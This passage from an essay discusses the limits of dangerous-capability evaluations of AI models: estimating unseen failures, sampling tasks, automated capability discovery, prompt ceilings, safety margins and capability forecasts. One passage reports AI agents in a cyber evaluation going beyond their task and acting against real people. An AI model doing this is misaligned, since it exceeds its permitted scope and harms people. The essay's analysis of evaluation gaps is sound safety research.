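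The expected harm from unseen kinds of failure can't exceed the missing mass multiplied by the worst-case harm, but we can't determine that worst case from the sample. With a missing mass of 1% and a worst case of $1 billion, the limit is $10 million per failure, compared with about $100 per failure for the known kinds in the example.

Severe failures may be overrepresented among unseen failures. Developers look hardest for severe failures and fix those they find, so any that remain are likely to be rare or hard to trigger.

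### Sampling from a list of tasks

The best argument for using these estimators on capabilities is that evaluators could build the missing list of tasks. They could compile 10,000 tasks from catalogues of attack techniques, laboratory procedures and expert suggestions, then draw from the list at random. The estimates would be valid for the tasks on the list, even if it left others out.

Suppose testers choose 300 tasks at random from a set of 10,000, and the model shows a dangerous ability on none of them. They can then be 95% confident that it would show one on fewer than about 100 of the 10,000. To lower that number to ten, they would have to test about 2,600 tasks with the same result. To be 95% confident that there are no such tasks, they would have to test 9,500.

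Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for one catastrophic capability, but evaluators can combine it with targeted tests. If experts pick out the 200 most dangerous of 10,000 tasks, evaluators can test all 200 with generous budgets and sample from the rest. This accounts for severity as far as the experts can judge it in advance. Each negative result still depends on how well evaluators elicited the capability, and they have to repeat the tests for each new model.

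Evaluators could also keep a log of surprises. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, which the evaluation was not designed to look for. Suppose 2,000 evaluation runs produce 12 such surprises of nine kinds, seven of them seen only once. The estimated chance that another run would show a new kind of surprise is 7/2,000, or 0.35%. Because surprises are unplanned, they suit the estimators better than planned results do, but the estimate still applies only to runs of the same sort.

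### Letting a model write the tests

A model can propose tasks much faster than people can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the scientist, explore the abilities of another, the subject. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees some of the tasks found so far and proposes a new one, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule.
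2. It tries the task on the subject and revises it up to five times, to fix mistakes and adjust the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the task with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task five times, and the result goes into the archive as a capability or a failure.

5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups and cost about $450. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in a row. Survey participants judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but less often on very difficult tasks, which are likely to matter most for dangerous capabilities.

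About 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the run, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not fully uncovered what GPT-4o can do. The 20% is a rough estimate of the missing mass, but they don't estimate how many tasks remained undiscovered.

The procedure isn't suited to estimating coverage. The scientist sees earlier tasks and is told to propose something different, so the search is adaptive. The filter also discards repeats, which are needed to tell kinds of task that appeared only once from common ones. To estimate coverage, evaluators could have the scientist propose tasks without seeing earlier ones, and record which earlier task each repeat matched.

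Even then, the result would depend on the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks, 5,000 rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, although GPT-4o was still the subject and still judged novelty. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave consistent collections, which shows that the method is stable, but a scientist could still overlook the same things every time.

The two collections could be treated as two testers' lists. On a map of the tasks, Sonnet's collection broadly covered the areas GPT-4o had explored and extended beyond them. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be about 3,200 tasks in total if 90% of GPT-4o's tasks had a match in Sonnet's collection, and about 5,700 if only half did. Shared blind spots would make either estimate too low, while differences in the two scientists' styles would raise it.

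All the tasks were short text exchanges, very different from a 40-hour attack on a network. Current models could write and attempt much harder tasks. A stronger scientist would propose a wider range of tasks, but the estimate would still cover only the kinds that scientist tends to propose.

### Estimating what better prompts could add

Spangher and colleagues apply species estimation directly to elicitation, asking how much further a model's score could rise with better prompts. They treat short prompt fragments, such as "no filler words", as the species.

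They collect fragments from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from the changes that GEPA made to its prompts. They measure how much each fragment adds to the score, then add the most useful ones to a prompt one at a time and record the score as the prompt grows. They use Chao1 to estimate the total number of fragments. They then fit a curve to the recorded scores, extend it to that total, and take its height there as the estimated ceiling.

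To check the curve, they fitted it to the early part of a run and predicted the later scores. They summarise the error as about 5% in the middle of a run. In a more detailed check on six benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1, the median error was about 0.02 when they predicted four to eight fragments ahead.

This is good accuracy over a short distance, but estimating the ceiling requires extrapolating much further. For HotpotQA, the curve covered 68 fragments, while the Chao1 estimate of the total was 337. That estimate is uncertain, since leaving out each of the three batches of fragments in turn gave totals from 159 to 498.

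Later scores should also exceed a 95% ceiling at most 5% of the time, but they exceeded the plain fitted ceiling 27% of the time. Spangher and colleagues then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already seen and used at least eight points for each fit, which cut the figure to 2.4% for predictions up to eight fragments ahead. But on five of the six benchmarks the new ceiling equalled the best score seen, so the method in effect gave the undiscovered fragments no value.

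That assumption is doubtful, because rare fragments were often more useful than common ones. On HotpotQA, fragments found once raised the score by 0.027 on average, while those found at least three times raised it by 0.004. The difference went the same way on four of the five benchmarks compared. These are gains in test scores, not harms, but they show that unseen items can matter more than their frequency suggests.

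Spangher and colleagues stress that the estimate covers only what their own samplers could reach. When a stronger model suggested the fragments, the estimated total for the same benchmark rose from 337 to 1,061. They also note that a ceiling over all possible prompts would be meaningless on benchmarks with fixed answers, because a prompt could contain the answers and the ceiling would always be a perfect score. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator would also have to consider tools, further training and longer attempts, which the prompt ceiling doesn't cover.

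### What evaluators use instead

Evaluators can't estimate how much of a model's full range of capabilities their tests cover, so they usually start with the harm. In a threat model, experts describe how someone could cause a disaster and which abilities that would require. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. This approach takes the severity of the harm into account from the start, but it assumes that the experts have thought of the important ways to cause a disaster.

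Developers can allow for error in their tests with a safety margin, adding protections when a model comes close to a threshold rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed it. OpenAI did this while preparing Astra, because its early evaluations could not rule out the Critical level. A margin is enough only if it is wider than the gap between what the tests elicited and what an attacker could elicit. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a margin of 0.1 above the score after 600 calls would have been far too small.

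Margins also need a scale on which distance means something. Irregular sorts challenges on real software and hardware into four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Difficulty for people is evidently an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model, so the zeros at the top level don't show how close a model is to succeeding.

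Safeguards reduce the chance that users can access a capability the model has. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers have to know which requests a model should refuse, so such safeguards are weakest for capabilities that nobody has listed.

Forecasts help evaluators decide when to test again and how large a margin to keep. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections.

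Suppose a developer judges that a model would become dangerous if it could handle tasks four times as long. That is two doublings, which take 16 months at the first rate but just over nine at the second. Forecasts like this depend on the trend continuing and on longer tasks of the same type being a good measure of the danger. They also require a series of past results, so nobody can forecast a capability until someone has thought of it and tested several models for it.
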